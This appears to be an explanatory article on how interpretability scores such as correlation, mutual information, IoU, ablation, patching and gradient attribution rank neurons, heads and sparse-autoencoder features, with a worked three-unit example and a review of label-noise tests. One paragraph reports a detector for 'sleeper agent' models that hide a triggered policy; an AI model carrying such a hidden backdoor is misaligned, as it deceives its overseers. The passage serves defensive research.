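# How the choice of score decides which neurons, heads and features look responsible

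## How components are scored, ranked and called responsible

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. In much of this work, a researcher picks something a model represents or does, such as recognising country names or refusing a dangerous request, and looks for the parts of the network that account for it. A network has far too many parts to inspect by hand, so researchers score each part, rank the parts by score and study those at the top. Papers often call these parts "responsible" for the concept or behaviour. Researchers can use many different scores, which do not all measure the same thing.

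### The components and the usual procedure

Most current work concerns transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds to them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the parts that researchers score. A neuron uses a row of weights to compute a single number, its activation, from one token's vector, then adds a fixed pattern back in proportion to that number. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes how much weight each earlier token should get and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current one. In image networks, the usual part is the convolutional unit, or channel, which applies one filter at every place in the picture to produce a map of activations.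 Some studies score rows of a weight matrix directly, which doesn't require running the model.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which has led many researchers to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, with only a few active at a time. According to Zhang and colleagues, an SAE typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions, so a single layer can yield a great many candidates. "Component" can mean a neuron, a head or a feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the narrower term "unit" for anything that gives one number per input. This excludes attention heads, whose output is a vector. To rank heads, a researcher first has to reduce each one to a number, such as the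 attention it pays to certain tokens or how much removing it harms the model's performance.

Researchers follow much the same procedure everywhere. They choose a concept or behaviour, a dataset and a score, compute the score for every component, and keep either the components above a threshold or the k highest. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) give a typical example in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*. They studied three language models with 768 neurons in each layer's output, treated every part-of-speech tag as a concept, ranked a layer's neurons for each tag and kept the top 10, 30 or 50. They did not tune these list sizes, and it is hard to see what they could have tuned them to, because a ranking alone does not show where the responsible neurons end.

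Researchers also make smaller choices before they rank components. Oikarinen and colleagues list the source of the concept labels (people, an existing dataset, another model), the inputs used, and whether to score whole inputs, tokens or pixels. These choices determine the base rate, the share of inputs that show the concept. For the methods that train a classifier, Fan and colleagues balanced their data to include as many words outside the concept as inside it. In ordinary text, most tags apply to far fewer than half of the words.

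### What a score can answer

Some scores measure whether a component responds to a concept by comparing its activations on inputs that show the concept with its activations on inputs that do not. Mean difference subtracts one average from the other. Correlation measures how closely activation and concept rise and fall together, and mutual information measures how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the concept. Other scores first classify each activation as active or inactive. Precision is then the share of activating inputs that show the concept, and hit rate is the share of concept inputs that activate the component. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both show the concept and activate the component, divided by the number that do at least one. All of these scores describe co-occurrence on one dataset. A component can respond strongly and still not affect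 the output, because a later layer may cancel what it wrote, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

Researchers test separately whether the concept can be read from a component, using a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from activations. A probe's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because probes trained on randomly chosen neurons can also do well. Fan and colleagues trained classifiers to predict parts of speech from random neurons in BERT, an early language model. They reached 81% accuracy with 30 neurons and 92% with 100, on data where guessing would give about 50%. With neurons chosen by the best selection method, accuracy was 95% and 98%. Information about parts of speech is apparently spread so widely that almost any small set of neurons is enough to predict them fairly well.

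Reading a model's activations can be enough for some purposes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger sets off a hidden policy. The detector was a single direction in activation space, computed from short dialogues in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from normal inputs with an area under the ROC curve above 99%. That is enough for an alarm, but "decodability is not causality", as Zhang and colleagues put it, and the result does not establish that the model uses that direction to decide anything.

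To find out whether the output depends on a component, a researcher has to intervene on the model. Ablation removes the component's contribution, activation patching replaces its activation with one from another run, and both measure the change in output. This normally takes a separate run for each component. Gradient attribution estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output with respect to each activation. This takes much less compute, but the slope describes the effect of small changes, so the estimate may be inaccurate for a large change such as removal. Zhang and colleagues rate the causal strength of ablation and patching as strong, gradients as moderate, probing as weak, and the size of activations as merely correlational. This ordering seems right as a guide to the type of claim each score could support, but a given ablation may still be badly designed, and Zhang and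 colleagues warn that interventions can introduce artefacts of their own.

Measures of response, readability and dependence can disagree in any combination. For example, a component that is active on all inputs may be vital to the output without responding to any particular concept. Calling a component "responsible" ordinarily means that the output depends on it, so papers that use the word after measuring only response or readability claim more than they measured.

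### Labelling a unit, or finding units for a concept

Papers also use the same scores for two jobs. In one, the researcher holds the unit fixed and searches for the concept that describes it best. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats this as the reverse of machine learning, which searches for a network that matches a given concept. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models that process protein sequences, computes the AUROC for each neuron and concept, which is the chance that a random token with the concept activates the neuron more than a random token without it. It flips the score for neurons whose activation goes negative on the concept, then labels each neuron with the concept that scores highest.

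Fan and colleagues do the other job. They hold the concept fixed and search for neurons.

A score can work for choosing a neuron's label but not for ranking neurons for a concept, or the reverse, because different quantities stay constant in the two tasks. If a neuron's activations are ten times larger than its neighbours', its mean difference is also ten times larger. This doesn't affect the choice between "dog" and "cat" as its label, since both scores grow by the same factor, but it does rank the neuron for "dog" above others that track dogs equally well. Base rates affect labelling instead. Neurons ranked for one concept are all scored with the same base rate, but "dog" and "animal" have different base rates, so a score that favours rare or common concepts can pick the wrong label for a neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues test scores on labelling, so their findings may not apply to ranking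 neurons for a concept.

Some pipelines label neurons before selecting among them. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) first labels every neuron in an image model and then, for a target such as "rug", takes the best match among the neurons with that label. The first step rules out a neuron labelled "carpet", even if it responds to rugs more strongly than any neuron labelled "rug".

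### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose a text says that John and Mary went shopping together and ends with "John gave a drink to". A language model should continue with "Mary", and researchers have found attention heads that copy the correct name to the output. To ablate such a head, a researcher sets its output to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and measures how far the model's preference for "Mary" falls. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Either replacement removes everything the head was carrying, so the preference may fall because the model lost something other than the name.

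Patching is more selective. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark it is. Components that encode only that the text is English, or that it concerns a location, have much the same activation in both runs, so patching them changes little. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead pick out components that track the language. A patching score therefore depends on the pair of prompts as well as the component.

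Steering adds to a model's activations instead of removing or swapping parts of them. A researcher can average the activations over requests the model refuses, subtract the average over requests it answers, and add the resulting direction while the model responds to a harmless question. If the model then refuses, the direction can push it towards refusal. Researchers can steer with an SAE feature in the same way by adding the feature's own direction. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that works may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

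Patching along a direction can change a model's answer through a route the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes an example from Makelov and colleagues. The direction they patched combined a part that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with a part that could affect the output but was normally inactive. Patching carried the signal from the first part to the second, which changed the answer.

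### Necessary and sufficient sets

A set of components is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the set can produce the behaviour on its own. Barez and colleagues measure necessity as the share of the model's performance that is lost when a researcher ablates the set, and sufficiency as the share that remains when the researcher ablates everything else. They recommend running the same tests on random sets of equal size. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), another protein-model study, tested sufficiency more simply, by setting every component outside a proposed circuit (a set of components that work together) to zero and checking whether the behaviour remained. Sets rarely score 100% on both measures, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

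Patching can test either property, depending on its direction. Copying activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run shows what the model needs to maintain the behaviour, while copying from a clean prompt into a corrupted run shows what is enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why the results differ. Suppose component C fires only if both A and B do. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so A looks necessary, but restoring A alone doesn't bring the behaviour back while B is still corrupted. If C instead fires when either A or B does, restoring A is enough, but corrupting A alone has no effect on the behaviour because B still makes C fire.

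The second case occurs in real models. When researchers ablate one of the name-copying heads, backup heads partly take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 0.7 of the lost effect, so ablating an important head would show only 0.3 of its contribution. An ablation ranking therefore places such heads too low. Each head in a perfectly redundant pair would score zero, although removing both would break the model.

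"Sufficient" is also ambiguous. In a toy circuit from the same paper, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and predicts "Prize". Restoring that neuron's clean activation restores the answer, so the neuron counts as sufficient. But that activation was computed with the head intact. Ablating everything except the neuron would stop "Nobel" from reaching it, and the behaviour would disappear. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a related objection to papers that patch a set of components, see the output change and call the set "the" mechanism, because other sets might have worked equally well and the experiment does not test whether the model could do without this one.

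Adding up the scores of individual components does not give the effect of ablating them together. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ablated 50 groups of 100 neurons and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the tokens of written-out reasoning. Ablating a whole group made predictions worse for 90% of the groups, but the individual effects of the same neurons summed to an apparent improvement in all 50.

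### How to tell whether two rankings agree

Spearman correlation compares the full rankings that two scores give the same components. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Barez and colleagues also propose using it, or Pearson correlation, to check whether a score that takes little compute tracks measured intervention effects.

However, papers mostly report the top of the list, and Spearman correlation is a poor measure of agreement there. If two rankings of 768 neurons differ only in that the first ten and the next ten have swapped places, their Spearman correlation is 0.99997, yet their top-10 lists have no neuron in common. If two rankings have the same top ten in the same order but everything below is shuffled at random, their correlation is only about 0.04. Fan and colleagues point out another problem with using it. Rank correlation assumes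 that both lists contain the same neurons, but they contain different ones once a researcher cuts each ranking to its top entries.

The simplest alternative is the shared fraction s, the proportion of one list that also appears on the other, for lists of equal length. Many papers use Jaccard overlap J, which divides the components on both lists by the components on either. It is the same formula as IoU, applied to lists. Two lists of k components with sk in common contain 2k − sk different components between them, so

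J = s / (2 − s).

Jaccard overlap is easy to confuse with the percentage of members that two lists share. Lists that share half their members have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.33, and lists with a Jaccard overlap of 0.6 share 75%. Fan and colleagues define overlap as intersection over union for their summary scores, but as plain intersection when comparing individual pairs of methods.

Either number needs to be compared with its chance level. If two lists each hold a randomly chosen fraction p of all components, then on average a fraction p of one list will also be on the other, and the expected Jaccard overlap is about p / (2 − p). For lists of the top 1%, that is 0.005, so an overlap of 0.1 would be twenty times chance. For lists of the top 30%, it is 0.18, so the same overlap of 0.1 would be below chance. For lists of 10, 30 and 50 out of 768 neurons, the formula gives an average of 0.020,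 close to the 0.021 that Fan and colleagues measured for their random ranking.

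## Formulas and a worked example: three units under seven scores

Take a dataset of 1,000 inputs, of which 100 show the concept (a base rate of 10%), and three units that are either on (activation 1) or off (activation 0). Unit A is on for 40 of the concept inputs and for nothing else. Unit B is on for 95 concept inputs, but also for 120 others. Unit C is on for 10 concept inputs and 880 others, so the concept mostly goes with C being off. Four counts describe each unit completely:

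| Unit | On, concept present (h) | On, concept absent (f) | Off, concept present (m) | Off, concept absent (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 60 | 900 |
| B | 95 | 120 | 5 | 780 |
| C | 10 | 880 | 90 | 20 |

Precision is h / (h + f), which gives 100% for A, 44% for B and 1% for C. The hit rate is h / (h + m), which gives 40%, 95% and 10%. Papers differ in which of the two they call precision. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activation, so their "recall" is precision as defined here and their "precision" is the hit rate.

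### Five scores that compare activations with the concept

**Correlation.** Write aᵢ for the unit's activation on input i, and cᵢ for the label, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. With n inputs, averages ā and c̄, and standard deviations σₐ and σ꜀,

correlation = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (n σₐ σ꜀).

For an on/off unit this reduces to

correlation = (hq − fm) / √((h + f)(m + q)(h + m)(f + q)).

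**Mutual information.** Measured in bits,

mutual information = Σ P(a, c) log₂ [P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c))],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of on or off with present or absent. At a base rate of 10%, the uncertainty about the concept starts at 0.469 bits. Knowing A leaves 0.324 bits, so A provides 0.145. Real activations vary continuously, and a researcher has to divide them into ranges before counting. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, used just two ranges, on and off, and found that finer divisions changed their rankings little.

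**IoU and F1.** Both ignore q, the inputs where the unit is off and the concept absent:

IoU = h / (h + f + m), F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate.

**Mean difference.** For an on/off unit, the average activation is just the share of inputs on which it is on, so

mean difference = h / (h + m) − f / (f + q).

**Probe accuracy.** The best possible classifier that uses only this unit predicts whichever answer is more common when the unit is on, and whichever is more common when it is off:

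accuracy = [max(h, f) + max(m, q)] / n.

A classifier that ignores the unit and always predicts "absent" is right on 900 of the 1,000 inputs, so the floor is 0.90.

### Two scores that measure the effect on the output

The remaining scores need an output, so let y = min(1.5, A + B), the sum of the two activations capped at 1.5. Suppose also that A's 40 inputs are among B's 95 concept inputs. Then both units are on for 40 inputs, where y is 1.5, and B alone is on for 175, where y is 1. C is not in the formula.

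**Ablation.** If a researcher replaces a component's activation a with a baseline value a′, the effect is

ablation effect = y(a) − y(a′).

Zero-ablation sets a′ = 0. Removing A lowers the output by 0.5 on 40 inputs, which averages 0.020 over the dataset. Removing B lowers it by 0.5 on those 40 and by 1 on the other 175, for an average of 0.195.

**Gradient times activation.** This estimates the same effect from the slope of the output at the current activation:

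attribution = (a − a′) · ∂y/∂a,

and with a baseline of zero it is simply activation times gradient. The slope with respect to B is 1 on the 175 inputs where B is on alone, because the sum is below the cap, and 0 on the 40 where both are on. The average is 0.175.

In language models, a′ often comes from a second prompt. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this formula for attribution patching and takes a′ from a counterfactual input. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) do the same when they have pairs of prompts, and set a′ to zero when they have only single prompts. They estimate every component's effect with two forward passes and one backward pass. They also subtract in the opposite order, so a component that supports the output gets a negative number. This doesn't affect their own selection, which uses absolute values, but it would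 reverse a list sorted by signed effect.

### The results

| Score | A | B | C | Order, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.61 | 0.60 | −0.84 | A, B, C |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.145 | 0.212 | 0.315 | C, B, A |
| IoU | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.01 | B, A, C |
| Mean difference | 0.40 | 0.82 | −0.88 | B, A, C |
| Best one-unit probe accuracy | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 | C, A, B |
| Gradient × activation (average) | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | B, then A and C tied |
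| Zero-ablation (average) | 0.020 | 0.195 | 0 | B, A, C |

Each unit ranks first on at least one score. The numbers are deliberately extreme, so they show only that the scores can diverge, not that they commonly do. However, IoU, mean difference and zero-ablation all give the order B, A, C. Ablation matches the other two by coincidence, because the match depends on the choice of output. If the output were C's own activation, ablation would put C first and the top five rows would not change.

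### Why the order changes

C moves between last and first because the scores treat sign differently. Correlation and mean difference are strongly negative for C, and IoU is close to zero because it treats only the on state as a detection. Mutual information and the probe can use the off state just as well. C is off on 110 inputs, 90 of which show the concept. If a researcher counted "off" as the active state, C would have 90 hits and 20 false alarms, and its IoU would be 0.75, the best of the three. Taking absolute values also puts C first, at 0.84 for correlation and 0.88 for mean difference. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) lists the absolute mean difference among the standard ways to rank neurons for a probe. Whether C should come first depends on what the researcher wants. C detects the concept's absence very well, which might be what a later layer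 needs, but few people would call it a "dog neuron".

Whether A or B ranks higher depends largely on the base rate. When B is on, the probability of the concept rises from 10% to 44%. When B is off, only 5 of 785 inputs show the concept. Both differences from the base rate contribute to B's mutual information. B doesn't improve accuracy, because 44% is still less than half. The best classifier therefore predicts "absent" whether B is on or off and scores 0.90, the same as with no unit. If the base rate were just above 12.3% and B's behaviour were unchanged, the best classifier would predict "present" when B is on.

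The effect is easy to see if the hit rate stays fixed, along with the share of other inputs that turn the unit on, and only the mix of inputs changes:

| Score (A / B) | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.63 / 0.23 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.82 |
| IoU | 0.40 / 0.07 | 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.40 / 0.84 |
| Best one-unit probe accuracy | 0.994 / 0.990 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.91 |
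| Mean difference | 0.40 / 0.82 | 0.40 / 0.82 | 0.40 / 0.82 |

Correlation, IoU and accuracy all favour A when the concept is rare and B when it is common. A researcher who balances the data before training a probe, as Fan and colleagues did, may therefore choose a different neuron than a researcher who uses ordinary text. The mean difference stays the same at every base rate, but this isn't obviously an advantage. At a base rate of 1%, about 93% of the inputs that turn B on do not show the concept, yet B's mean difference is still twice A's.

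Accuracy also works poorly for rare concepts, because the many inputs where the unit is off and the concept is absent dominate the score. This is one reason it did badly when Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics. Gurnee and colleagues chose F1 for their probes because they cared more about the inputs that show the concept. They also computed the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between two on/off variables, and got largely the same results, unlike in the example here.

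Real units have graded activations, unlike the on/off units in this example, so researchers must choose how high an activation counts as "on". Suppose B's activation is 0.5 on its 95 concept inputs and 1 on its 120 others. With a threshold of 0.4, its IoU is still 0.43. With a threshold of 0.75, only the 120 inputs without the concept remain, so its IoU falls to zero and A ranks first. Oikarinen and colleagues usually count a fixed share of each unit's highest activations, such as the top 5%. For this dataset that would be 50 inputs, and since 100 show the concept, no unit could have an IoU above 0.5. They choose the share that works best for each metric on a small validation set of neurons.

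### Information that never reaches the output

C has the highest mutual information and the best probe accuracy, yet removing it changes nothing. These results are consistent because the scores describe different parts of the network. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish the function that maps the input to a unit's activation from the one that maps that activation to the output. Five of the seven scores concern only the first function.

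Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in real models. They identified neurons whose activations predicted facts about people, such as gender, occupation and whether the person is alive. When they ablated these neurons one at a time to try to show that the model used them, performance on classifying those facts barely changed. They suggest that the model may have computed the fact earlier, with these neurons merely responding to it, or that other neurons may carry the same information and make up for the loss. Ablating single neurons can't distinguish between these explanations.

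A large ablation effect may have little to do with the concept. B's average effect of 0.195 is a total of 195 spread over 1,000 inputs, and 120 of that total, more than 60%, comes from inputs without the concept. Averaging over only the 100 concept inputs gives 0.20 for A and 0.75 for B. B still ranks above A here, but with other units the order could change.

Averages also don't show how often a component is active. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared attributions averaged over many film reviews with the effects of ablating SAE features in individual reviews. Many features with high average attributions were inactive in any given review, so ablating them there did nothing. For attributions to a linear probe, the average rank correlation between the size of the attribution and the size of the effect was −0.27,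 but it was +0.29 among active features alone.

### Flat gradients and redundant units

A's attribution is zero even though removing A changes the output. Whenever A is on, B is on too, and the sum of 2 is above the cap, so a small change in A has no effect and the gradient is 0. When A is off, the gradient may be 1, but it is multiplied by A's activation, which is 0.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give a formula that relates zero-ablation to the gradient. They wrote it for a network's inputs, but it also holds for hidden activations. The effect of zero-ablation equals the activation times the *average* gradient as that activation goes from zero to its actual value, with everything else held fixed. When both units are on, the gradient for A is 1 until A reaches 0.5, where the sum hits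 the cap, and 0 from there to A's actual value of 1. The average gradient is 0.5, and so is the ablation effect. Gradient times activation uses only the gradient at A's actual value, which is 0, so it gives A a score of 0.

A popular compromise, integrated gradients, averages the gradient while all activations rise together from the baseline. With A and B both at t, the sum reaches 1.5 when t = 0.75, so each unit gets 0.75. Averaged over the dataset, A gets 0.030 and B gets 0.205. These scores add up to the average output, 0.235, as they do in general with this method. A's score is larger than the effect of removing A, which is 0.020. SHAP, the method that Xie and Al-Moubayed tested, also gives each unit 0.75 when both are at 1. It builds on Shapley values, which average what a component adds over every order in which the components could enter. A adds 1 if it enters first and 0.5 if it enters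 after B, which averages to 0.75.

Redundancy can hide components from the gradient as well as from ablation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output saturates as soon as either of two inputs is on. When both are on, each input scores zero under both ablation and the gradient. Lowering the cap in our example from 1.5 to 1 has the same result for A, whose ablation effect drops to zero.

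Even with the cap at 1.5, A and B are partly redundant. The separate effects of removing each add up to 0.215, while removing both lowers the average output by 0.235. Amjad and colleagues ablated neurons in groups because they had noted that a joint ablation often does more damage than the sum of the single ones. The sum can also overstate the joint effect. If the output were the product A × B, removing either unit or both would lower the average output by 0.040, so the sum would be twice the joint effect.

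Scores of response have the same difficulty with groups, as two examples from Amjad and colleagues show. If two neurons always have identical outputs, they have the same mutual information with the class, and a top-k list may include both although the second adds nothing. In the other example, the class is present when exactly one of two neurons is on and absent otherwise. Each neuron alone is independent of the class and has zero mutual information with it, but together they determine it completely, so ranking single neurons by mutual information would miss the pair.

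### Multiplying an activation by ten

Now let A's activation be 10 instead of 1 whenever it is on. Its mean difference rises from 0.40 to 4.0, which puts it far ahead of B's 0.82 and C's −0.88, even in absolute terms. Its correlation stays at 0.61. For a concept with base rate p, the two are related by

correlation = mean difference × √(p(1 − p)) / σₐ,

and multiplying A by ten also multiplies its standard deviation σₐ by ten, which cancels. Mutual information and the best probe's accuracy do not change, and neither does IoU if "on" still means any activation above zero.

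The formula also explains why A has a slightly higher correlation than B with only half the mean difference. A is rarely on, so its standard deviation is only 0.196, against 0.411 for B, and a smaller standard deviation gives a higher correlation for the same mean difference.

The dependence on scale matters in practice because mean difference takes little compute, so it can serve as a first filter. Gurnee and colleagues recommend it when speed is essential, and they used it to choose which neurons to pass on to more careful probing methods. A filter that kept two of the three original units would keep B and C. It would drop A before anyone trained a probe on it, even though A has higher probe accuracy than B.

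A gradient also depends on scale. If A's activation were ten times larger and the next layer divided it by ten, the model would behave the same, but the gradient with respect to A would be a tenth as large. Multiplying the gradient by the activation cancels this effect, but it also changes what the score means. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, one returning 1.05 times the sum invested and the other 10 times. The gradient ranks the second higher, which is right for deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, multiplying each gradient by the sum invested ranks the first higher, because it accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000.

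### When scores must agree

IoU and F1 always give the same order. Oikarinen and colleagues prove this by writing one in terms of the other:

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

F1 rises whenever IoU rises, so the two scores rank units in the same order on any dataset, and reporting both adds nothing to the ranking. In the example, F1 is 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.02 for C.

More of the scores rank units the same way if every unit is on for the same number of inputs. Counting the top 5% of each unit's activations as "on" ensures this, barring ties. If the concept and dataset are also fixed, the count h determines the other three counts. As long as the units overlap with the concept more than chance would produce, a higher h then means a higher precision, hit rate, correlation, IoU, mean difference (of the on/off values) and mutual information, and the best probe's accuracy never falls. This agreement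 isn't guaranteed when choosing a label for a unit, because the concepts' base rates differ.

Mutual information must rise with absolute correlation when activation and concept are jointly Gaussian, meaning that together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. For a correlation ρ,

mutual information = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²),

so a correlation of 0.6 or −0.6 corresponds to 0.32 bits. A label that is either present or absent is never Gaussian, however, so the usual case in interpretability falls outside this rule. A and B break it: A has the higher correlation and B the higher mutual information.

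Attribution and ablation agree when the output is linear in the component between the baseline and the actual activation, and both scores use the same baseline. If y = wa + (terms without a), replacing a with a′ changes the output by w(a − a′), and the gradient formula gives the same value. The example meets these conditions on the 175 inputs where B is on alone, so the two scores agree exactly there. All of their disagreement about B comes from the 40 inputs above the cap. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) explains that, for smooth functions, gradient times activation keeps only the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, while ablation also includes the higher-order terms in that one component.

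The baseline matters even if everything is linear. With y = A + B, setting B to zero has an average effect of 0.215. Setting B to its average instead has an average effect of exactly zero, because the output rises on inputs where B was off and falls where B was on, and these changes cancel on average.

Effects can fail to add up even when a model is linear in each component separately. The product A × B is linear in A and in B, and attribution matches ablation for each, but the sum of the two effects overstates the effect of ablating both. Ancona and colleagues prove that attributions give the right total for every group only if the model as a whole behaves linearly, in which case all the methods they studied coincide. A shallow network that classified film reviews was close to linear. Larger models have to be tested experimentally. Marks and colleagues, for instance, found that the simple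 gradient estimate was accurate for most SAE features but too low in the earliest layers.

Xie and Al-Moubayed trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from SAE features in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. For the linear probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times activation gave identical scores, as the algebra requires. Adding a layer of 32 ReLU neurons to the probe (a ReLU outputs zero for any negative input) lowered the rank correlations between the three methods to between 0.42 and 0.80. The methods still agreed fairly well with each other, but at best only weakly with steering tests on the language model. When the researchers steered with each feature and measured how far the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved, the size of the shift correlated with the size of the attribution at 0.28 at best. This may be partly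 because the attributions explained the probe's prediction, while the steering tests measured the language model's.

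## Tests on units whose function is known

The worked example shows how scores come to disagree, but not which one is right, because its three units had no agreed function. Some units in real networks do have a known function. An image classifier, for example, has one output unit for each class, so the correct label for its "lizard" unit is "lizard", and a score that is higher for another label is wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues used units like this to test 18 scores.

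### Nineteen evaluations in one form

Researchers check the labels of units in ways that look unrelated. Some pay people to look at the images that activate a unit most, some compare activations with an annotated dataset, and some ask a language model to predict the activations from the label. Oikarinen and colleagues wrote 19 such methods as functions of the same two vectors, in a framework called NeuronEval. One vector holds the unit's activation on each input, and the other holds whether the concept is present in that input or how probable it is. The score is the formula that compares the two vectors.

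The most common human study measures only precision. Raters see only the unit's top-activating images and judge whether the label fits them. They never see images that show the concept but don't activate the unit.

A small example from the same work shows why that is a problem. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a "pets" neuron is on for the first three. Four candidate labels get these scores:

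| Label | Precision | Hit rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU singles out "pet". Precision is also perfect for "animal", because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal, and hit rate is also perfect for "dog" and "cat", because every dog and every cat activates it.

### Deleting labels and adding them

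Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general checks. The missing-labels test deletes each of the concept's labels with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow, like "dog" for the pets neuron. The extra-labels test adds the label to random inputs until about twice as many inputs have it, which imitates a label that is too broad, like "animal". If the original label was right, the score should fall in both tests. A score passes a test if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. It must pass both tests on real units and on simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

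Some of the 18 scores are new here. Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the averages. AUC is the chance that a random active input has a higher concept label than a random inactive one, counting ties as half. Reversed AUC swaps the roles of activation and label, which makes it the AUROC that *Induction Meets Biology* used. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision and hit rate at each cut-off for counting the concept as present. When labels are yes/no and the concept is rare, it is roughly precision times hit rate.

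The table gives the share of real units whose score fell, averaged over eight sets of units from image and language models.

| Score | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Hit rate | 46% | 100% |
| Reversed AUC | 53% | 100% |
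| Mean difference | 60% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% |

Only the first five pass. Two scores missing from the table gave mixed results, and the rest failed.

The averages make IoU and F1 look slightly better than they are. On the output units of a scene-classification network, deleting labels lowered both scores for only 57% of units. This is probably because the threshold seems to have counted only a handful of images per unit as active. When a unit is active for four out of a hundred images that show the concept, its IoU is about 0.04, and deleting half the labels barely changes that.

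Errors in real labels aren't random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on one image model with actual broader and narrower classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The same scores passed and the same ones failed, though some of the failing scores did much better. AUC fell for 52% of units with real broader classes, against 17% with random extra labels, presumably because a real broader class often far more than doubles the number of labels. The random test may therefore be too strict for AUC, but AUC still fails with real classes.

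### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

A unit that matches its concept perfectly has an accuracy and IoU of 1. If the concept appears in one input in a thousand, as a class does in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, then deleting half the labels makes 0.05% of the answers wrong and lowers accuracy to 0.9995. Doubling the labels lowers it to 0.999. In both cases IoU drops to 0.5, and it would at any base rate, because its formula leaves out the inputs where the unit is off and the concept is absent.

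AUC has a similar problem with extra labels. They fall on about one in a thousand of the inactive inputs, so a randomly chosen inactive input almost never has one. Mean difference has the same problem with missing labels. If a random half of the concept's inputs lose their labels, the half that keep them have about the same average activation as the full set, and the rest join a pool of unlabeled inputs so large that they barely change its average. Both scores do change, but by less than 0.001 at this base rate. Precision under extra labels and hit rate under missing labels don't fall at all, however common the concept is.

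Results on real units support this. Oikarinen and colleagues used a dataset of bird photographs with labels such as wing colour, keeping only labels that apply to at least 5% of the photographs. In a model trained to predict these labels, AUC fell for every unit in both tests, and mean difference fell for 95% of units in one test and 99% in the other. In an ImageNet model, doubling the labels lowered AUC for only 30% of output units, and deleting half the labels lowered mean difference for 49%.

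An accuracy of 0.9995 is still below 1, so the right label would win in a noiseless comparison. The 0.001 cut-off tests whether the margin is big enough to notice, and failing it is a less serious fault than putting the labels in the wrong order. With real units and imperfect labels, however, a margin that small is easily lost.

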